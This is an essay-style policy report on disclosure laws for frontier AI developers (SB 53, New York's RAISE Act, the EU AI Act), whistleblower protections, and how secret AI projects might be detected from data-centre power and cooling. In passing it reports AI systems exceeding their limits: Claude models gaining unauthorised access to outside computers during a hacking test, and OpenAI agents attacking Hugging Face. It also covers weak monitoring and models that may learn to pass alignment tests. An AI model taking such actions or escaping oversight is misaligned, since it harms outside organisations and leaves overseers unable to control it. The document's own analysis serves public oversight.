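Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think openness was bad because it would intensify the race to AGI and let someone who cut corners win. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he explains that he changed his mind because he now believes the race is happening anyway, and rivals will go about as fast as they can whatever anyone announces. He expects the first company to reach AGI to keep it quiet for months while a few dozen people decide whether it is safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of the first group's concerns to take seriously.

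His historical comparison is the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did. This kind of secrecy prevents oversight by people who might have stopped the project, without keeping it from the rival it was meant to exclude.

Kokotajlo's compromise keeps the weights private and opens nearly everything else that bears on safety. Companies would publish their internal models' best scores once the models passed certain benchmarks. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models each company uses internally. Companies would also publish a safety case, the full argument that the system does not endanger the public, and let their employees criticise it without asking permission. He estimated that this would put ten to a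 thousand times more brainpower into checking the work.

This proposal answers much of Hibbard's argument and fits Bostrom's and Krakovna's judgements reasonably well. It would not give outsiders control, since the same small group would still make the decisions, as Kokotajlo admits. Researchers would also have to trust that a company had given them the models it really uses. And publishing internal scores would show competitors what is possible, which is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate that risk, because the foreign governments they most want to keep from learning this will probably find out through spying and hacking.

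## Laws that make frontier AI developers disclose

Legislators have made part of Kokotajlo's compromise mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to explain how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. The laws let developers keep their designs and weights secret, which is far more secrecy than Hibbard wanted, but they limit developers' freedom to decide what the public learns about safety.

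### What each law asks for

California adopted a disclosure law, SB 53, after a stricter bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 is intended to carry out the experts' recommendations and is much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

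The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it will do then, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models that it uses only internally. The company writes the framework itself but must follow it. If it changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

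A developer must also publish a short report whenever it releases a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. Developers may not make false or misleading statements about these risks, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

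Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries, or the incident reports, under the state's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act was similarly softened. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. She signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended text from the New York State Senate copies California's thresholds and much of its wording, but is stricter in some ways. Developers must report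 an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, can add further reporting rules. Those developers must also file a statement every two years naming their main owners. These filings create only a register, not the licences Hughes had suggested for dangerous AI systems, because the act gives the office no grounds for turning a company down.

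The EU AI Act places basic duties on nearly everyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model. They have to publish only summaries, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. The EU rules therefore give the regulator more information than California's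 do, but they may give the public less information about safety.

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models. Heavier duties apply above 10²⁵ operations. |
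| What the public gets | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same, and a list of the large developers that have registered | Summary of the training data. Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed. |
| What only an authority gets | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Incident reports and technical documentation. Under the Code, the full framework and model reports. |
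| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay". Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
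| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027. |
| Attempts to override or delay | Presidential order of December 2025 against state AI laws | The same order | The Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay other parts of the Act, but not these duties |

The penalties differ much more than the duties do. For a violation, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue risks a $1 million fine under California's SB 53 and up to $300 million in the EU. A fine of 0.01 percent of revenue will not change what a company does, so SB 53 has to work mainly through embarrassment, which requires outsiders to notice the violation.

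DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order cannot itself override a state law. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Congress has not passed one. A leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the bill was better than passing nothing. He also reprints a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that the company had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

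### The first year of SB 53

According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already published frameworks before the act required them. The act made it illegal for a company to break its framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less in the enforceable document. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older and better-known safety policy. Nathan Calvin, who works for Encode, a sponsor of SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025), complained that the new document was weaker and had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. I find Calvin more persuasive, because the act already lets a company rewrite its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes its reasons.

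In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the act by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work alone for long periods. The case is a fair example of how the act should work, since outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with its published framework. But OpenAI had written the framework and could offer its own reading of it. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, so the group could do little more than complain.

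Nobody outside government yet knows how many incidents developers have reported. California's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, and New York's a year later. The total may be small, because an incident is reportable only if someone is killed or injured, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely.

Four incidents at Anthropic probably fall outside the legal disclosure requirement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking a hacking test and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and published an account anyway.

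Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff discovered in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. One case proves little, but this one illustrates Brin's argument about error well, because preparing transcripts for an outside reader helped expose a mistake.

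The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, measures openness more broadly, covering training data, computing power, and how people use the models and what effects they have. Companies averaged about 40 points out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had changed some of the criteria and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba also scored poorly, even though all three had released model weights. That edition appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it gives a baseline for judging the act's results. A company could comply fully with SB 53 and still score poorly, because the act requires very little disclosure about data or computing power.

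### What readers of a published report do not see

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is a good test of how much a published report reveals, because METR's staff could compare it with a version that the public cannot read. It goes well beyond what SB 53 requires, running to 186 pages by the count of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. It also contains things that a company would rather not admit. One of these, the main story in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. The report also disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to tell the public about Model 2, because it requires a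 public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. That is a serious gap in the law if Kokotajlo is right that the first company to reach AGI will keep it quiet for months.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

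Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also convinced the reviewers that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about whether Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. To its credit, Anthropic did not veto the review or black out any part of it, though it had the right to do either. However, outsiders might not learn of a review that a company had vetoed.

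The same thing happened with the report's account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version said that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was true but less informative than "about 2" would have been. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

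That review was part of a larger METR study, for which Anthropic shared extensive internal data as well as the private report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is an example of Bostrom's information hazard, and the reason may well be sound. However, the company whose risks are in question also decides what is too hazardous to publish. METR was still able to state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

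SB 53 has a weaker version of that rule. A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to compare the original with the redacted version. METR's reviews are evidence against Hibbard's outright rejection of confidential auditors, because METR's reviewers told the public something important about Anthropic's monitoring that the company's own report had not. Hibbard's worry about small groups still applies to how companies choose these auditors and what they let them say.

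Readers might learn less than they hope from even a complete report. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because companies do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. If a model does well on alignment tests, for example, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is well behaved or has learned in training to pass such tests. A law that makes companies publish their results would not give readers an agreed way to interpret them.

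### Did the early proposals lead to these laws?

Hibbard noticed the resemblance. In June 2025 Amodei called in the *New York Times* for a national transparency standard for AI companies, and Hibbard added the news to his web page that month without comment. The same newspaper had rejected his own articles on AI transparency in 2019 and 2023. He had also sent a submission on transparency to the White House in October 2016, during its consultation on AI, and complained the next month that the resulting report underestimated AI's impact. This record shows that Hibbard was following Amodei, but it is not evidence that Amodei had read Hibbard's work.

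The documented history of SB 53 starts with the vetoed bill and the governor's experts. It includes the advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, but not Brin, Mann, Goertzel or Hibbard. The act's findings cite the experts' work and the developers' existing frameworks, and do not mention those four either. Amodei's reasoning also differs from theirs. He wants a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for its competitors. Brin would rely mainly on competitors looking for faults in each other.

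Some supporters of mandated disclosure came from the side that had argued for secrecy. Kokotajlo, for example, wrote a *Time* article with the policy writer Dean Ball in October 2024. They wanted companies to disclose new capabilities and publish safety cases, and they wanted the law to protect whistleblowers. SB 53 is also closer to Bostrom's preferences than to Hibbard's, because it requires companies to disclose information about their governance and safety assessments but lets them keep their code and methods private.

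The act resembles these earlier discussions in other ways, though no connection is documented. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, which Yudkowsky and Hughes were discussing long before legislators were. It also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that might help people like Goertzel's friend Urban who cannot pay for server time, but only once the legislature provides the money. I think people who worried about the same problem probably arrived separately at some of the same remedies.

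### Whom the laws miss

The American laws largely miss small companies, even those with enough money to train frontier models. Suppose a start-up with a rich backer and no revenue trains a model above the threshold. It must not lie about catastrophic risk, and it must report incidents and publish a basic report when it releases the model. But the civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up faces no fine under these laws for breaking those duties. It also does not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of using its model internally. If it never releases the model, it does not have to tell the public that the model exists. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and might need further legislation. New York also exempts accredited universities when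 they do academic research.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is high but within reach. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a round figure for illustration, would take about 3,200 years to get there, but ten thousand such chips would take just under four months. A project that uses half as much computation falls outside both American laws, however dangerous its model is. It would still exceed the European threshold, but the European law would apply only if the project meant to put the model on the European market.

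Foreign developers can mostly avoid these laws by staying away from the places that passed them. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly there. California's attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff, customers or property in the United States.

These laws also largely exclude military projects. The EU Act exempts systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes. New York's definition of a developer covers only nongovernmental bodies. California's act excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The laws would therefore cover almost none of the secret projects that worried Hughes most.

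All three systems can still miss a rogue project that ignores the law, because they rely on developers to identify themselves. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider each year whether outsiders could verify which companies the act covers, but neither state act assigns any agency to search for companies that have not come forward. Members of the public can report an incident to the state, but only if they know the project exists. They are most likely to hear of it from someone who works there, and SB 53 gives some of those people legal protection.

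## Whistleblower protection inside AI companies

Employees of an AI company come closer to practising sousveillance on it than anyone else, because they watch their bosses from below and have access to records that outsiders never see. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published safety framework with its public releases, but only an insider can compare a framework with what a company does in private. In a statement released by Senator Coons's office (2025), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that employees have "firsthand knowledge" of practices that may endanger the public.

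Insiders can still miss things. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform, for about two and a half days. California later sued, and its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI's staff had far better access to the agents than Hugging Face did, but that access helps only if someone uses it to monitor them.

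### What keeps employees quiet

AI companies have ordinary reasons to make their staff keep secrets, such as hiding their training methods from rivals, but OpenAI went much further. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. They also had to promise not to mention the agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

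Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity clause, and that the company had never used it. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise. In July whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators.

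Equity discourages criticism even without such a clause. Employees who own shares lose money if a public warning lowers the company's value, and those who resign lose any shares that have not yet vested.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks they feared broke no law. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

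The hardest request for companies to grant would be letting employees go public when other channels have failed, because the employee decides when that has happened. A mistaken employee could publish information that is dangerous to spread, which Bostrom called an information hazard, and nobody could take it back. But if employees can never go public, a company can safely ignore the concerns they raise internally.

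### Three sets of protections

California's SB 53, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act now before Congress each meet some of these requests. Counsel Stack reproduces SB 53's main clause, and U.S. Congress publishes the federal bill. Legisletter's *S. 1792* summarises the bill's two main terms, "AI violation" and "AI security vulnerability". The EU directive originally covered other areas of EU law, such as product safety, and has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

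| | California, SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | "Covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff |
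| What they must reasonably believe | That the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53 | That someone broke a federal law while building or using AI, that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or that poor security could let someone steal advanced AI | That the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law |
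| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | A regulator, the Justice Department, Congress, or a person in authority at the company | The employer, a national authority or an EU body, and in limited cases the public |
| Remedy for retaliation | A court order while the case continues, and attorney's fees for those who win | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Temporary relief and full compensation, and the employer must prove that it had other reasons |

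Large developers in California must give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that a director accused in a report does not receive the summary. These rules make it difficult for directors to claim they did not know about a problem, but they do not require anyone to fix it.

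The main complaint about SB 53 is that it protects too few people. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, one supporter of broader protections said legislators had "winnowed" the clause down to certain staff and certain threats. I think the critics are right about staff, because a company may not know in advance which employees will notice a danger. Someone who maintains the servers might notice it before the safety team does.

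The federal bill would cover many more people. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* stresses that they would need only to act in good faith, not to prove that anybody broke the law. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* reports that more than twenty public interest groups urged Congress to pass the bill in June 2025. A year later, it was still with the Senate committee that received it on introduction, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview*.

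### One report under three laws

Suppose a software engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco notices that her team lets an internal model rewrite its own training code overnight. The company promised in its published framework that a person would review such changes, but nobody does.

An employee who reports that a large developer is breaking its own framework has a good case under SB 53, which requires the developer to follow it. She does not need to show that anyone is in danger. If assessing risks is not her job, she probably isn't a covered employee, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees under Californian contracts are protected when they report violations of the act. She could go to the attorney general, or to a manager with the power to stop the practice.

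A whistleblower's case would be much weaker if her company had promised only "appropriate oversight" in its safety framework. The company could say it had kept its promise, much as OpenAI relied on the wording of its framework when the Midas Project accused it of a violation. She would then have to argue that the practice itself was dangerous. If the danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only covered employees who report it, and only if it meets the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. A company can therefore reduce its employees' protection by writing a vaguer framework.

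Under the federal bill, she would not be protected just for reporting that the company broke its framework, because no federal law requires it to have one. She could argue that the company was deceiving its customers, which federal consumer law forbids, or that it had failed to respond to a substantial danger. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum scale for such a danger. It would also protect her if she were a contractor or took her evidence to a member of Congress.

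If she worked in the company's Paris office, she could use the confidential reporting channel that the European Commission's AI Office opened in November 2025. If the company had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, officials there could compare her account with the full framework. A model used only inside the company may fall outside the AI Act, but the directive would still protect her if she had reasonable grounds to think the act applied. She could go public if she got no adequate response within three months (six in complicated cases), or at once if the danger to the public was imminent. This rule on going public is the closest any of the three comes to what the 2024 letter called for. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has proposed adding a similar rule to the federal bill.

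### Talking to an evaluator

Neither American text lists independent evaluators among the people an employee may tell. This omission matters because evaluators depend on candid answers from staff, and METR's reviews of Anthropic have been among the most informative disclosures so far.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

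OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what information it meant, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers were careless with secrets or were punished for candour. In Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three say that the company's messages about the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because the colleagues don't know what the grounds were either.

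### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on the first stage of training AI models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

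Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. He still owned equity in OpenAI. He told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. His warning was a forecast by a well-placed witness, and he published no evidence of misconduct. A whistleblower law would have done little to help him, since he accused nobody of breaking a law and spoke to the public.

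Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei continued to build AI while saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026).

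*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, although the Republican leadership showed no sign of urgency. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the speaker of the New York City Council, who had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, invited Coxon to a hearing on AI safeguards.

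David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, had more direct experience of disclosure. In three and a half years at the company, he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that the company's culture was broken and that AI companies needed the rigour of nuclear plants. His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

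Robinson also published no secret documents, but his essay is stronger evidence of how one company works than Coxon's posts are. Besides what the published reports contained, he knew how much time the company allowed for the work behind them. Readers usually can't learn that from the reports SB 53 requires.

### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told employees who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. A resignation can deprive a company of scarce talent and of the credibility that a respected safety team gives it. It also frees the person to speak without fear of being fired. In 2016, Hibbard similarly hoped that the best developers would refuse to work on secret projects.

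The argument for staying is that each departure removes someone who can watch the company from inside. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that if the members who care most about quality leave first, an organisation loses the people most likely to complain. If only ten people on a safety team of forty would report a serious problem, and those ten follow Bengio's advice, none of the remaining thirty would report it. Coxon could describe the pressures he had seen up to September, but he cannot report what Anthropic does after that.

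Hubinger's post shows that some employees can criticise their company publicly and keep their jobs. But he could do so only because Anthropic tolerated it, and a company can become less tolerant at any time. Whether an employee should stay therefore depends partly on whether speaking up internally changes anything.

There is little public evidence that AI companies act on concerns raised only internally. Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, spent about three months in 2023 and 2024 warning the company that its image generator produced violent and sexual pictures. Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had reported only after he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and CNBC covered the story. OpenAI likewise dropped its non-disparagement terms after Vox exposed them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who sent OpenAI's board a memo about weak security, said that he received a formal warning for it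 and that the company later cited the memo when firing him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to the firing.

No confidential report is yet publicly known to have made a frontier AI company change course without pressure from the press or regulators. The closest case is the fourth security incident at Anthropic, which staff found while preparing transcripts for METR. But they were doing assigned work, and their discovery did not require the company to change its plans.

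The public hears more about internal reports that fail, because a company that quietly fixes a problem has no reason to announce it, while an employee whom it ignores may go to the press. The public record therefore does not prove that internal reports fail. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports that covered employees send to the state, but it will not include reports that employees make only inside their companies.

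## Can a secret AGI project be detected?

If nobody inside a secret project blows the whistle, outsiders have to find it from the traces it leaves. Early advocates of openness disagreed about whether it would leave any.

### Two early answers

Goertzel and Pitt wrote in 2012 that monitoring AGI development "would be next to impossible". They compared it with monitoring nuclear weapons, whose tests have large physical effects that other countries can detect from far away. Even so, treaties against nuclear weapons research have not fully worked, and a country that ignored a ban on AGI would be much harder to catch.

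Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that anyone could tell inspectors what to look for. The same learning program might improve a search engine or form part of an AGI. A dozen AGI experts had held a workshop largely to devise tests for telling the two apart, but they reached no definite conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt asked who, if a government banned the use of AI in stock trading, would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing the approved formula with something cleverer. They thought a ban that failed could be riskier than no ban. Law-abiding countries would stop while "rogue nations" carried on, so AGI would arrive somewhat later and be built by people who cared less about ethics.

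Hibbard took nearly the opposite view in his 2016 reply to Alexander. He thought the computing power behind a human-level AI would reveal it, and so would the contact with the outside world it would need to keep learning. He added that AI would be good at detecting secret AIs, but didn't explain how.

Goertzel and Pitt were thinking mostly about code, while Hibbard was thinking mostly about machines. Code leaves almost no trace, but a building full of computers uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. The chance of detecting a dangerous project therefore depends largely on how many computers it needs.

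### What a large data centre gives away

The computing equipment at the largest known AI data centers can draw more power than the city of San Diego uses on average, which is about 800 megawatts (MW). According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest known site in November was New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic share, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 was next at 946 MW, followed by OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW.

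Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how outside analysts identify AI data centres and estimate their power. They look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units outside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite pictures of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They can also estimate a site's power from its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied about 210 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

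Anyone can do much of this work, because some satellite pictures are free and many local governments put permits online. This may be the closest anyone has come to Brin's open city, where citizens can look through the cameras themselves. It also works to some extent in China. For Huawei Horinger, a site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI estimates 170 MW of power and computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit.

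The estimates can be quite wrong. About 80 percent of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 might be anywhere from 680 to 1,320 MW. Epoch AI's analysts once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they applied their formula for cooling towers to a different kind of cooler. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. On 3 December 2026 the database covered about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 79 percent). Sites below 100 MW are harder to find.

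A more serious limit is that the owners of these sites were mostly not hiding them. They applied for permits, and some boasted about their chips. Finding these sites is only weak evidence that anyone could find one whose owner had done neither.

### How small a site escapes notice

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite pictures reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

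Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10 MW limit on a test by Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike an office, a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 identified crypto-mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. An electricity company can spot a 10 MW customer without knowing whether the customer is training an AI.

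A calculation shows what these limits mean for a secret project. Suppose that it wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Californian and New York laws begin to apply. Suppose also that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. With 100,000 chips, the time needed is:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

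The same sum for smaller sites gives the following results.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Power | Signs outside, if nobody disguises the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 140 MW | Large cooling plant, substation, heavy electricity use |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 14 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for the size of the building |
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 1.4 MW | Chillers like those on a supermarket |
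| 64 | 50 years | 90 kW | Nothing distinctive |

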